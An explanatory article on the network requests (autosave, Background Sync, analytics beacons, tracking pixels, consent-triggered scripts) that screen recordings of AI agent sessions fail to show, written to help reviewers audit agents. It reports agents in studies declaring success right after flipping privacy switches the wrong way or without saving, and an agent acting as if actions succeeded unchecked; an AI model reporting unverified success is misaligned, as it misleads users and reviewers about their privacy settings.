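# Network requests that screen recordings of AI agent sessions do not show: autosave, beacons, form capture and prefetching

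## What an agent recording contains, and what a network request is

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen, moving a pointer and typing. People use them to fill in forms, test websites and move data between programs. To check what an agent did, a reviewer usually looks at an agent recording, meaning the screenshots or video that the operator keeps of the session.

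Web pages also exchange data with servers without changing the screen. A page may save a draft while the agent types, report a click to an analytics company, or download the next page before anyone opens it. Screenshots and video don't show this traffic, so a reviewer who wants to know what data left the browser needs a second kind of record and has to know what it can prove.

### How the agent works

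An AI agent's model outputs actions, and a separate program carries them out. OpenAI's developer guide describes the process. The program sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions. The program performs them in order, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. In one of the guide's examples, the model returns a click in a search field, at pixel coordinates (405, 157), followed by typing "penguin", and the program takes a screenshot only after performing both actions.

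Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same cycle for Claude models, under the name "agent loop". Claude can request 17 kinds of action and often requests several at once, for example a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program answers the click and the typing with "OK", and returns an image only for a screenshot or a zoomed detail of one. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and suggests that developers instruct it to take a screenshot after every step. Without that instruction, the number of screenshots depends largely on how often the model requests one.

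The trend is towards fewer screenshots per action. OpenAI now recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that operate the browser or desktop. One script can contain many clicks, with loops and conditions, and in its guide, OpenAI says to take a new screenshot only after "a short group of actions".

Other agents work partly from text. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can read a page's accessibility tree, an outline of its links, buttons and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. Claude can then click a labelled button or set the value of a labelled field without first finding it in a picture. The same toolset includes a function that lists the page's network requests, but Anthropic leaves it off by default, partly because the list would expose the model to more content that the page controls. When a developer turns it on, the list gives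 each request's method, address, status, content type and timing, but not the data inside. In the default set-up, neither the agent nor the reviewer sees the page's network traffic, so asking the agent what the page sent will not help.

### What two current recorders keep

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building business agents. Its computer-use feature became generally available in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. For each run, Microsoft stores a "session replay", a series of screenshots with controls for stepping through them, alongside a list of actions with their types, screen coordinates and times. The log also covers the instructions, the websites and desktop applications the agent accessed, the credentials it used, and how often it called on a human.

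An administrator can reduce this detailed record, for example by choosing a setting that stores everything except the screenshots. The detailed logs expire after seven days unless someone chooses a longer period, but the ordinary transcript of the run keeps basic logs and screenshots regardless. The listed contents do not include network requests. The entry for websites comes closest, but the name of a site that the agent visited reveals little about which other servers its pages contacted or what they sent. Microsoft's *computer using agents now deliver more secure ui automation* advertises the feature with the words "See every computer-using agent action", but a request that a page makes on its own is not an agent action in this sense.

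Warp, a company that makes a terminal and coding agents, produces edited video instead. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* explains that the agent's desktop runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where Warp's software records it. The software then cuts the stretches in which the agent was planning, idling or waiting on a network call. It adds ripples where the agent clicked, trails where the pointer moved, and labels for key combinations. Ordinary text entry is labeled only "typing…" so that the annotation does not leak sensitive input, though the form field presumably stays visible. A recording ends at 10 minutes or 1 GiB, and Warp discards it if someone cancels the conversation during recording. In July 2026 Warp also said that if the editing failed, the user received the uncut video without annotations.

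The cuts can remove most of a session. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents' speed, timed an open-source agent, Agent S2, on 37 desktop tasks and found that planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time. At that rate, ten minutes of work would leave between about half a minute and two and a half minutes of video. Newer agents may well spend their time differently. But the page stays open while the model thinks, and its scripts can keep running and sending requests during the minutes cut from the video.

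Warp says that reproducing bugs is one of the strongest uses of its videos, because "the recording either shows the bug or it doesn't". This is fair for visible faults, such as a button that stays highlighted when it should not, but not for network traffic, because a browser can send any number of requests that the recording does not show. Upstash, which records browser sessions as video for audit trails and other uses, also bases what it records on what happens on screen. Its video follows the foreground tab, and the recorder stops automatically after three minutes without on-screen activity.

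### Requests and responses

A browser communicates with a web server by sending a request, and the server returns a response. Suppose that someone presses a heart-shaped button on a recipe website to save recipe number 318. The browser might send this:

```
POST /saved-recipes HTTP/1.1
Host: recipes.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"recipe": 318}
```

The first line holds the method, POST, and the path, which together with the host on the second line makes up the address. The lines beginning "Host" and "Content-Type" are headers, which carry information about the request, here the server's name and the format of the data. After the empty line comes the payload, the data itself. The server might return:

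```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Location: /saved-recipes/52
```

The status code 201 means that the server has created something new, in this case an entry in a list of saved recipes. Codes in the 200s mean the request succeeded, codes in the 400s mean there was a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. The response also has a header, which gives the address of the new entry.

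The site's code, rather than anything in either message, determines what the person at the screen sees. The heart turns red only if the programmer wrote code to fill it in when the 201 arrives. Without that code, the server still stores the recipe, but the page doesn't change.

### GET, POST and the rule that GET is safe

HTTP, the set of rules for these messages, has several methods, of which GET and POST are the most used. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the official standard, defines GET as a request to transfer the current version of whatever is at an address. Browsers send a GET to open a page or load an image. A POST sends the server data to process in its own way, such as the fields of a form, a message for a discussion board, or a new database entry.

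A POST carries data in its payload. A GET normally has no payload, so a form that uses GET puts what the user typed into the address, after a question mark. The standard recommends POST for sensitive information, which may otherwise end up in the address. A reviewer who searches only payloads for an email address can therefore miss one sent in the address of a GET.

The standard classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that it is essentially for reading and the browser neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Search engines can therefore follow links automatically, and browsers can fetch pages in advance to save time, with some assurance that fetching a page will not buy or delete anything. POST comes with no such assurance. A payload does not by itself make a request unsafe, however, since *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a safe method that carries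 one.

Whoever builds the website is responsible for safety in this sense. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that the web server software cannot enforce it, and that the application running on the server has to implement it correctly. Fielding gives the example of content-editing software that puts commands into addresses, such as "page?do=delete". If the site carries out that command when it receives it in a GET request, any program that visits every link will delete pages.

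A GET can have side effects even on a well-built site. Most servers log each request, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. The standard allows such effects, and under it the client (the program that sent the request) "cannot be held accountable" for behaviour it did not request. This rule is about software and does not settle who is responsible for an AI agent's conduct. In a log, a GET is weak evidence that anyone meant to change something, though something may still have changed. A POST shows that the browser sent something for processing, but the reviewer still has to find out what the server did with it.

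### Background requests

A background request is a message that the browser sends to a server without any visible change on the screen. This definition applies whatever method or technology the request uses. On the recipe site, the POST is a background request if the heart stays grey, but not if it turns red.

Recordings have other gaps that are easy to confuse with missing network requests. A screenshot from a browser tool captures only the visible part of the page, so a reviewer may miss a ticked box further down. Scrolling or taking a taller screenshot would show it.

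Screenshots also miss what happens between them. If an agent clicks, types and presses Enter before the next screenshot, a warning can appear after the click and disappear before that screenshot. Continuous video would probably catch it, unless editing removed those seconds.

A recording can also accurately capture a page that displays something false. For example, a page might show "Saved" as soon as someone clicks, even though the server then rejects the data. Reloading the page and taking another screenshot will often expose the error. OpenAI's guide advises developers to check the saved result before they report success.

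In all of these cases a better video could help, because the missing fact was, or could have been, on the screen at some moment. A background request leaves the page unchanged, so a sharper image, a higher frame rate or an uncut video would not reveal it. The evidence has to come from a record of the traffic itself, such as a log made inside the browser.

### An invented example: the insurance form

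In this invented example, a user asks an agent to fill in an online insurance quote form but leave it unsubmitted so that the user can review it first. The agent types the user's email address in the correct field. It then types the phone number in the postcode field, notices the mistake and deletes the number. As it works down the page, it moves the pointer over several links without clicking any. Finally, it closes the tab instead of leaving the form open for the user.

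The video shows an unsubmitted form with a legible email address. Nobody has pressed the "Get my quote" button. The phone number appears in the wrong field for a second or two. In a recording made of screenshots, it may not appear if the agent typed and deleted it between two screenshots. A recorder like Warp's would add a pointer trail and the label "typing…". A reviewer would conclude from this that the agent followed the instruction not to submit, and would be correct that the agent didn't press the button.

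OpenAI's guide tells developers to keep users in control of data transmission and says that typing sensitive information into a form "counts as transmission". The June 2026 version, OpenAI's *Computer use*, counted contact information as sensitive and told agents to ask before typing such data unless the user had already approved that use. It also treated visiting a web address containing the data as transmission. By this standard, the agent transmitted the email address and phone number as soon as it typed them, even though it later deleted the number.

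The rule is a precaution and isn't evidence about any particular website. Some forms send nothing until someone presses the submit button, while others send text as it is entered. The page's code determines which kind this insurer uses, and the video looks the same either way.

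## Autosave and delayed sending by service workers

Websites often autosave text by sending it to the server before anyone presses a button, so that the server has a recent copy if the browser crashes. In an agent session, this means that text can leave the browser at a moment the agent didn't choose. If a site uses a service worker, which is a script that the browser keeps for that site, the page can show a message as sent after the agent presses Send, even though the request leaves later or not at all.

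### How autosave works

Web pages react to typing through event listeners, pieces of code that run when something happens. Suppose that the recipe website lets users write notes on a recipe. It could save them like this:

```
let timer;

notes.addEventListener("input", () => {
  clearTimeout(timer);
  timer = setTimeout(saveDraft, 2000);
});

notes.addEventListener("blur", saveDraft);

function saveDraft() {
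  clearTimeout(timer);
  fetch("/drafts/318", { method: "POST", body: notes.value });
}
```

The "input" event occurs every time the text in the field changes. Each change restarts a 2,000-millisecond timer, so the timer runs out only after two seconds without typing. The "blur" event occurs when the user leaves the field, for example by clicking on another one. The page sends the whole text of the field to the server when the timer runs out or the "blur" event occurs. This code doesn't change the display, so the POST is a background request. Some sites add a small "Saved" label, and a reviewer can infer from it that something left the browser, but not what was sent.

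People often correct a mistyped word within a second, before the autosave timer runs out. An agent's program types quickly and then waits for the model, and these waits can take up most of a session. A two-second timer will often run out during a wait, so the server receives the text as it stood after that typing action, including any mistakes. If the model types and corrects the text within a single batch of actions, the server may never receive the mistake.

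How the program enters text also affects whether the timer starts. Simulated key presses cause an "input" event, but a script that writes a value straight into the field does not unless it also triggers the event. Without the event, the page can show text for which no timer is running.

### Drafts in the browser and on a server

WordPress, software that runs many of the world's blogs and company websites, saves drafts at a fixed interval. WordPress' *wp_functionality_constants()* sets this to one minute unless the site specifies another value. The newer block editor once used 10 seconds instead, as aduth pointed out in *Block Editor*, a ticket in the project's bug tracker, but later versions follow the setting. A reviewer who wants to know how often a WordPress site saved an agent's text therefore has to check that site's version and configuration.

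The block editor also keeps a backup in the browser. The hosting company DreamHost explains that this copy preserves typing that the server never received, for example because the connection failed. Saving a copy in the browser's local storage sends nothing over the network. On screen, it can look the same as a server copy, and reloading the page may restore the text in either case. Opening the draft in a second browser, logged in to the same account, shows whether the server has the text, because only the server's copy will appear there.

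Text saved to a server may still be unpublished. WordPress keeps at most one autosave per user for each post, and an autosave never overwrites the published version. If an agent edits a live page and leaves without pressing the update button, visitors continue to see the old text. When the user next opens the editor, it shows a notice with an option to restore the autosave. A reviewer could correctly report that the agent published nothing, even though the autosave sent its edits to the server.

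### Text that the agent deletes

Deleted text may remain on the server, depending on how the site stores versions. In a hypothetical example, an agent mistakenly pastes the user's phone number into a WordPress post and removes it 20 seconds later. The site saves drafts one minute and two minutes into the session.

| Time | Event | Autosave on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0:50 | The agent pastes the number | Does not contain it |
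| 1:00 | WordPress saves the draft | Contains it |
| 1:10 | The agent deletes the number | Contains it |
| 2:00 | WordPress saves the draft again | Does not contain it |

Someone who inspects the autosave afterwards will find no phone number, because the new copy has replaced the old one. A log of the network traffic would show the number in the payload of the request sent at 1:00. If the agent had pasted the number at 0:20 and removed it at 0:40, no autosave would have sent it. A reviewer who had only screenshots could not tell these two cases apart.

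If the agent presses "Save draft" at 1:05, however, WordPress stores a revision, a separate copy of the post at that moment. It keeps every revision by default, although a site's owner can set a limit. The editor has no button for deleting revisions, but programmers can call a function to delete them. The number would stay in the post's history after the agent had removed it from the text.

Google Docs keeps a version history without anyone pressing Save. According to Google, its Drive storage service adds an entry to a document's revision history each time the content changes, but may merge entries, so a program that requests the history may not get every change. According to *Method*, a Google reference page for programmers, the list may also omit older revisions of frequently edited documents, and the history shown in the editor may be more complete. A phone number that the agent typed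 and deleted could therefore still be in the history even if a program can't find it. Removing it is also hard, because Google lets programs delete old versions of images and videos but not of Docs or Sheets.

Version histories can also help a reviewer because they don't depend on the agent recording. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, the editor shows who last changed a document and when. However, agents often work in the user's own account, and the history then lists the agent's edits under the user's name.

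### Shared documents

In a shared document such as a Google Doc, other people who have it open see text almost as soon as the agent types it, so OpenAI's advice to treat typing as transmission is literally correct here. If an agent types a colleague's salary into the wrong paragraph and deletes it five seconds later, the other readers may already have seen it. The video shows the figure appear and disappear on the agent's screen, but it doesn't show the other readers' screens.

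According to Google's *Manage file revisions*, only people with editing rights or higher can retrieve a document's revision history through Drive's API. A reader without those rights might see the salary live but be unable to look it up later. An editor who was away at the time might find it in the history the following week. A list of who had the document open at that moment would help establish who could have read the salary, but it would not prove that anyone did.

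### Switches that apply at once

On some settings pages, changes take effect only when someone presses a Save button, so a wrong flip of a switch does no harm before then. Other pages send a request as soon as someone flips a switch, and another if they flip it back.

Suppose a user asks an agent to hide a profile from search engines on a page that saves each change immediately, and the profile is already hidden. The agent flips the switch, rereads the label and flips it back. The last screenshot looks the same as the first, but the browser has sent two requests, and the profile was visible to search engines for the seconds between them. A test that expects one final request on Save would not fit this page. A few seconds of visibility to search engines will rarely matter, but if a switch emails all the user's followers or starts a paid subscription, flipping it back may not undo the effect.

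Agents make mistakes with on-off switches, or toggles. *WebSP-Eval*, a 2026 study by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, tested eight models on 200 security and privacy tasks on 28 live websites. The tasks included turning off marketing emails, rejecting cookies and hiding profiles, and 98 of them involved a toggle. When the agents had no directions to the right page, four models failed more than 45% of these 98 tasks because of the toggle itself. Among those four, the number of failures ranged from 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 64 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, had 18 such failures.

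These counts are approximate because a model identified the cause of each failure and the researchers checked only a sample of its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a count of zero for every type of page element, but a manual review of some of its failures found five in which it misunderstood the state of a setting. All eight models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer of these errors.

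Many failures began when the agent misread the switch's current position. Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks, most of which involved turning something off, once with the relevant settings initially on and once with them initially off. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 tasks only when the settings started on and 8 only when they started off, which fits a tendency to click switches that are already in the right position.

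The study supports the concern about switches that apply at once, but it doesn't measure the size of the problem because the researchers didn't separate those switches from ones that need a Save button. In some of their examples, the agent plainly flipped switches the wrong way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to keep a Reddit profile out of search results but turned on the option to show it there. Gemini 3 Pro was told to turn off three kinds of message on the football site Goal.com but turned all three on. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to prevent search engines from indexing the user's name on Quora but allowed it. Each agent declared success straight after the last flip, so its mistake made the user's privacy worse if the site applied the switches at once, but had no effect if the site required another click.

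Other agents changed the right settings but stopped before saving them. On the games platform Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off two kinds of email but did not scroll down to the "Save Changes" button, so Steam never stored the new settings. GPT-5 Mini made the same mistake with Reddit's video autoplay setting.

The grading also relied on the screen. Three models, instructed to trust the screenshots over the agent's own log, judged each run by majority vote. In a comparison with human labels, most of the judges' errors involved small elements such as toggles and checkboxes. Ramesh and colleagues deliberately measured success on the page, not whether the website honoured the new setting. If a switch moved on the screen but the server then rejected the change, the judges could have counted the task as a success. For a switch that applies at once, a network log would normally show the request and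 the server's status code, but not whether the company later respected the choice.

### What a service worker does

A service worker can send data for a website even when none of the site's pages is open. A page registers the worker by giving the browser the address of a script, which the browser downloads, installs and activates. The worker can then receive a "fetch" event whenever a page it controls makes a request. It can answer from a stored copy, pass the request on to the internet, or save the data to send later.

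*Service Workers*, from the documentation for the popular browser-automation tool Playwright, compares a service worker to a proxy between the page and the network. Many sites use service workers only to load pages faster and work the same way without them. For a reviewer, though, service workers mean that a page's requests may not match the network traffic. When a page requests a file that the worker already has, the worker can supply its copy without anything leaving the browser. The worker can also send a request when there is no page to screenshot. Some tools list a single fetch twice, once for the page and once for the worker.

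A new service worker controls only pages that load after it activates, unless its code claims pages already open. In an agent's fresh browser, the worker may therefore handle no fetch events from the first page. That page can still use the worker for delayed sending, which requires the worker to be active but not to control the page.

### Background Sync

Delayed sending usually relies on an interface called Background Sync. The Web Platform Incubator Community Group (WICG), where browser developers draft new features, publishes the specification. WICG's *Web Background Synchronization* illustrates it with a chat program:

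1. The page puts the message in an "outbox", which is storage inside the browser.
2. The page registers a sync under a name, "send-chats".
3. The browser starts a "sync" event in the service worker. This happens immediately if the browser is online, or otherwise when the connection returns.
4. The worker reads the outbox and sends its contents to the server in a POST.
5. When the server has responded, the worker removes the messages from the outbox and notifies any open pages, so that they can update their display.

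The registration holds only the name, and the message stays in the site's own storage. If the page registers the same name several times before the event occurs, the browser combines the registrations. Archibald's *Introducing Background Sync* gives the example of a user who writes five messages offline and triggers one sync event on reconnecting. The code in the WICG example would send all five in one POST, so a reviewer can't count messages by counting requests.

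A page can register a sync only while the user has a window of the site open, but the sync event may fire after that window has closed. Chrome doesn't ask the user for permission. Archibald, who introduced the feature for Chrome in 2016, recommended it for emails, document updates, changes to settings and photo uploads as well as chat. A settings switch can therefore change on the screen while the new setting is still waiting to be sent.

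Archibald also pointed out that a chat program can add the message to the conversation "straight away", since the worker will deliver it, and this makes the program feel faster. It also makes a screenshot of the conversation weaker evidence that the message was sent, because the page may only have accepted it. He recommended Background Sync even on connections that seem good, because it protects against someone closing the tab while the data is being sent.

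Other sites queue a request only if sending it normally fails. An example in *workbox-background-sync*, Chrome for Developers' documentation for a Google code library, does this with each POST request. In browsers without Background Sync, the library retries the queued requests whenever the service worker starts.

Neither example handles every failure. The browser's fetch function reports an error when it gets no response, but treats a response with status code 500 as a completed request. In the WICG example, the worker would then delete the message from the outbox even though the server failed to process it. The log would contain a POST with the full text of a message that the recipient never got. Sites can avoid this by checking the status code first.

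### Retries and time limits

WICG leaves the timing of retries to the browser. If an attempt fails, the browser may schedule another. It sets a property called "lastChance" to true when it will make no further attempts. The site can use this property to show the user a notification, if it has permission.

Chrome and Edge are based on the open-source project Chromium. By default, Chromium (2015) attempts a sync up to three times and lets each attempt run for up to three minutes. Its scheduling code sets a wait of five minutes after the first failure and fifteen after the second. If the browser stays online throughout, the third attempt should begin roughly 20 to 26 minutes after the first. After a third failure, the browser drops the sync registration, though the message can remain in the outbox until the page registers a new sync.

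Chromium's developers can change these numbers through remotely configured experiments. A retry also waits for a connection, so any time offline adds to the delay. A laptop that is offline overnight can send the message the next morning.

*Periodic Background Sync*, a Chromium design document by nator from January 2019, explains that a waiting sync does not keep Chrome running on desktop computers. On Android, the operating system can wake the browser when the connection returns. The newer scheduling code still requests a wake-up only on Android, and never for a private browsing profile. On a desktop, then, the browser can send the message after the tab closes if the browser itself is still running. Otherwise the message waits until someone restarts the browser with the same profile.

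### Browser support and related interfaces

In May 2026, Can I use's *Background Sync API* listed support in Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung Internet, but not in Safari or Firefox. MDN's *Background Synchronization API* labels the feature "Limited availability" and says it works only on HTTPS pages. The WICG draft is not an official web standard. Developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, objected that the draft had no section on security and that periodic background work would probably drain batteries. Agents can encounter the feature in Chrome and other Chromium browsers. In Firefox, a well-built site will send the message directly from the page.

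A related interface, Periodic Background Sync, lets a site run its service worker at intervals, for instance to download the morning's news. WICG's *Web Periodic Background Synchronization* requires a permission for this and advises browsers to limit how often it runs. Chromium's default minimum interval is 12 hours. Chrome also requires a history of engagement with the site and a network the user has used before, according to web.dev's *Richer offline experiences with the Periodic Background Sync API*. An agent's newly created browser has no such history, so periodic requests are unlikely there but more plausible in the user's everyday browser.

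A separate proposal, WICG's *Background Fetch*, covers uploads and downloads of large files that continue in the background and that the browser shows to the user. WebKit's developers considered it safer than Background Sync for some of the same purposes. A recording of the whole desktop might capture the browser's progress display, but screenshots of the page alone might not.

### A message that leaves after the recording ends

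Most agents depend on a model that runs on a remote server, so an agent usually stops working when its computer goes offline. Delayed sending is more likely to go unnoticed when only the website is unreachable. In an invented example, an agent uses a web chat in Chrome on the user's laptop to tell a supplier that an order is cancelled, but the chat company's server is down for two minutes.

The agent presses Send at 14:00, and the message appears in the conversation. The service worker tries to deliver it and fails. The agent sees the message on the screen, reports that it has finished and closes the tab at 14:01, when the recording ends. Chrome stays open. At 14:05 the worker tries again, the server accepts the message, and the supplier receives the cancellation.

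The final screenshot is misleading at 14:01 but correct at 14:05, when the message is sent. If the network log stops when the recording does, it contains one failed request, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the supplier never got the message. If the user calls the supplier at 14:03, hears that no cancellation has arrived and decides to keep the order, the message will still go out, because closing the tab did not cancel it.

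According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, was similarly concerned that periodic sync may surprise people by letting the browser run a site's code long after they have left the page. *Intent to Ship* acknowledges that the concern also applies to one-off sync, but responds that the browser controls when the events occur and how long they run. This limits abuse, but a reviewer still can't see events that occur after the log ends. With Chromium's default limits, an operator would need to keep logging for about half an hour after the agent's last action to cover every retry, and longer if the computer goes offline.

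WICG warns that late sending can also disclose the user's IP address to the site after the user has left the page, and that someone watching a different network may learn which site the user visited earlier. If the laptop moves from the office to a café before the request is sent, the chat company receives the café's IP address, and no action by the agent at that time explains the request.

### A message that never leaves

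Now suppose the same agent runs in a temporary browser in a data centre. Everything on the screen is the same until 14:01, when the operator saves the video and destroys the browser along with its profile. This also deletes the outbox and the sync registration, so there is no retry at 14:05 and the supplier goes on preparing the order. The two recordings can be identical, although the message arrives only in the first case.

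Temporary browsers are otherwise a sensible choice, since they prevent one task from affecting the next. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, started each run of their privacy tasks with a copy of the same Chrome profile, so that every agent met the same conditions. A message still waiting to be sent in one copy would not be in the next.

The period in which a message can be lost is normally short, because Chrome starts the sync immediately when it is online and a working server responds within moments. But an operator who shuts down the browser as soon as the model reports success may do so before the server responds, and a server failure extends the period to minutes. Waiting a little before shutdown would prevent many losses. For an important message, the agent or the operator can log in to the same account from a second browser and check that the message is there. This also catches cases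 where the server returned an error and the worker deleted the text.

Operators can also turn service workers off, for example with a Playwright setting that blocks them. Archibald's sample code sends data directly from the page if service workers are unavailable, so a failure is more likely to appear while the agent is still watching. However, according to Playwright's documentation, a site that relies on a service worker may behave differently without one, so a test under this setting may not match what happens in the user's own browser.

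## Analytics beacons, and how an agent's clicks set them off

Background Sync delivers data that a user meant to send, such as a chat message. Many websites also send reports about the visitor, such as which pages they opened, which buttons they pressed and how long they stayed. A beacon is a small request that sends such a report and needs no reply. An agent triggers beacons by opening, clicking and closing pages, as a human visitor does. Its clicks can also change how many companies receive beacons, because some sites load advertising scripts only after a visitor accepts cookies.

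### Sending data from a page that is closing

A browser may cancel an ordinary request when the page that made it closes. This is a problem for analytics, because a report on a whole visit is complete only at the end. W3C, the consortium that publishes the beacon specification, says programmers used to get round this by blocking the browser, which made the user wait. They used either a request that froze the page until the server replied or an empty loop that kept the page busy while the request went out.

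The sendBeacon function removes the wait. The page gives the browser an address and some data, and the browser sends the data in a POST even if the page has closed by then. The recipe website could use it to report clicks:

```
const clicks = [];

document.addEventListener("click", event => {
  clicks.push({ label: event.target.innerText,
                ms: Math.round(event.timeStamp) });
});

document.addEventListener("visibilitychange", () => {
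  if (document.visibilityState === "hidden") {
    navigator.sendBeacon("/collector",
      JSON.stringify({ page: location.pathname, clicks }));
  }
});
```

The first listener notes the label and time of each click. The second sends the list when the page becomes hidden, for example because someone closes the tab. If an agent presses "Delete recipe" and then "Cancel", the payload might be:

```
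{"page": "/recipes/318", "clicks": [
  {"label": "Delete recipe", "ms": 4210},
  {"label": "Cancel", "ms": 19873}]}
```

The recipe is still there, but the site now has a record of both clicks. The browser also sends the receiving site's cookies with the report unless its privacy settings block them, so the server can often link the report to an account or an earlier visit.

A page also becomes hidden when someone switches to another tab. The code above never empties its list, so an agent that leaves the page twice sends the earlier clicks twice. A reviewer who adds up the clicks in all the beacons will count too many. Because the code passes the data as a string, the browser labels it as plain text, and a search of the log for JSON payloads would miss it.

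The function returns "true" once the browser has queued the data, whether or not the server receives it. The page can't read the server's reply. The browser normally sends a beacon as soon as the page calls the function, unlike a delayed sync. In the insurance example, the agent's last action is to close the tab, so a beacon would go out just as the operator's recorder and logger may be stopping, and they could miss it.

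The W3C recommends the "visibilitychange" event because it is the only one guaranteed to fire on mobile devices when a page closes or moves to the background. But Kenny writes in *The fetchLater API Origin Trial*, an article for Chrome developers, that the events that signal the end of a page have difficult corner cases in different browsers and sometimes don't fire, especially on mobile. A log with no closing beacon is therefore weak evidence that the site had no code to send one.

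Sites can send beacons before a visit ends. *Beaconing in Practice*, an experiment on reliability, attempted six beacons during each page load, the first in the opening lines of the page and the last when the page became hidden. It describes the moment when the page finishes loading as probably the most common time for analytics code to send a beacon. An agent can set off this kind of beacon just by opening a page.

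Private browsing does not stop beacons either. The W3C advises browsers to keep them working in that mode, partly so that websites can't detect that someone is using it.

### Keepalive requests and fetchLater

The fetch function, which sent the autosaved notes in an earlier example, has a "keepalive" option that protects a request in the same way. According to MDN's *Firefox 133 release notes for developers*, it improves on sendBeacon by letting the programmer choose a method other than POST and letting the page, if still open, read the server's reply. Mayya (2024), in *Intent to ship Fetch Keepalive*, mentions saving form data as one of its uses, so a request sent as a page closes may contain a draft and not just statistics.

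Chromium has code that can retry a keepalive request after a network failure or certain server errors if the site opts in. The retry can happen even after the browser has shut down the process that ran the page, so a failed request in a log may be followed shortly by a successful copy.

WHATWG's Fetch Standard limits the combined payloads of a page's unfinished beacons and keepalive requests to 64 kibibytes. That is about 65,000 characters of plain English, far more than most forms contain. In Mozilla's bug tracker, dholbert reported that Firefox accepted beacons over this limit, and the report was still open in August 2025.

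With the newer fetchLater function, a page gives the browser a request in advance, and the browser holds it until the user leaves the page or a set time passes. MDN's *Window* warns that the exact sending time is unknown, because the browser may send the request earlier or later than the page asked. A page can cancel a waiting request and replace it with an updated one, so one beacon at the end can cover the whole visit. A reviewer who watches the traffic while the page is open might see nothing, even though the browser is already holding the report.

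The WHATWG standard limits each tab to 640 kibibytes of these waiting requests, with at most 64 kibibytes for any one server. Addresses, headers and payloads all count toward these limits. Under the standard, the requests also bypass the site's service worker, so a log of the worker's activity won't contain them.

Browsers differ in which of these functions they support. Can I use's *Beacon API* lists sendBeacon in Firefox since version 31 and in Safari on iPhones since version 11.3, and Web features explorer, a catalogue of browser features, has classed it as widely available since October 2020. Firefox was the last major browser to add keepalive requests, in version 133. Compatibility data in Chromium's code repository lists fetchLater in Chrome and Edge from version 135, but not in Firefox or Safari. In March 2026, Web features explorer's *fetchLater* reported that about 4.2% of page loads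 in Chrome used the function, so an agent that visits many pages in Chrome will probably load some that use it. Firefox and Safari may add fetchLater too, because Chromium recorded favourable responses from the developers of both.

### One-pixel images and Meta's Pixel

A page can also send a report by including an invisible one-pixel image. The browser requests the image with a GET, and the address contains the report. This works in almost any browser and needs no script. Meta offers such an image as one version of its Pixel, which advertisers use to track visits to their own websites. In a basic example, the address contains the advertiser's ID number and the event "PageView". A longer example adds a product number, a value and a currency.

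The image version works only once per page load, can't report a click on a button, and can carry only as much data as fits in an address. Most of these limits don't apply to the script version. According to Meta, the script sends an ID number, a Facebook cookie, the buttons that visitors click, their labels, and any pages that open as a result. It also sends the names of form fields, such as "email" or "quantity", but not what someone typed into them unless the site's owner has set it up to do so.

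A button's label can be sensitive on its own. Suppose an agent comparing appointment times on a clinic's website presses "Book a fertility consultation" to see the calendar, then leaves without booking. If the clinic uses the script version, Meta may receive the label, the page address and a cookie that identifies the user. The video shows the agent opening and closing the calendar, but not the request to Meta.

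### What loads after a cookie banner closes

Many sites ask for permission before they load tools like this. According to its documentation, c15t, a program that manages cookie consent for websites, loads the script for Meta's Pixel only after the visitor allows marketing. The documentation tells programmers to check that a "PageView" request then goes to Meta. If the visitor later withdraws consent, the script stays on the page until the next reload, but c15t instructs it to stop tracking.

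Clicking "Accept" can therefore start new traffic. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, studied how often this happens when AI agents browse live websites. They selected 2,000 popular sites and had two agents visit up to ten pages on each. Both agents ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, with instructions to favour links within the site and dismiss overlays that were in the way. One agent, built on the browser-use framework, worked mainly from the page's text and a numbered list of its elements. The other, SuperScraper, worked from annotated screenshots and operated the mouse and keyboard through the operating system.

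The researchers then had an ordinary crawler, a program that loads pages by fixed rules, open the addresses that the agents had visited. They counted the tracker organisations on each page, meaning the owners of outside domains that the search company DuckDuckGo lists as advertising, analytics, session-replay or social-media trackers. Browser-use recorded an average of 6.00 per page, 1.5 times the crawler's 4.01 at the same addresses. SuperScraper recorded an average of 7.24, 1.7 times the crawler's 4.29. SuperScraper's figures leave out the first page of each site because its log lacked most of the network data there.

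These numbers count companies, not beacons, and they don't show what any company received. They may also be too low, because Sakib and colleagues excluded media files from the responses they captured and so may have missed a company that appeared on a page only through a one-pixel image.

To see what the agents' clicks did, the researchers reran browser-use on a smaller set of sites, logged every click, and got usable results from 445 sites. The agent made 273 consent-related clicks on 140 of those sites. It explicitly accepted 201 times, pressed something vaguer, such as "OK", 47 times, opened the cookie settings 23 times, and rejected cookies once. The remaining click fitted no category. An automatic classifier sorted the clicks, and the researchers estimate that it found about 79% of the consent-related ones, so the true total is probably higher.

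They called a consent click confirmed if the site registered a change of consent within 15 seconds, for example by writing a known consent cookie. On the 69 sites that allowed a comparison, an average of 9.2 new outside domains supplied scripts in the 10 seconds after a confirmed click. After ordinary clicks that loaded a page, the average was 1.0. What the page did next made a large difference, as the averages per click show:

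| After the click, the page | New script domains after confirmed consent | New script domains after an ordinary click |
|---|---|---|
| Led to another page | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Reloaded | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Stayed as it was | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Most of the new domains belonged to advertising companies. One of Meta's script domains first appeared after confirmed consent on 34% of sites, compared with 10% after ordinary clicks.

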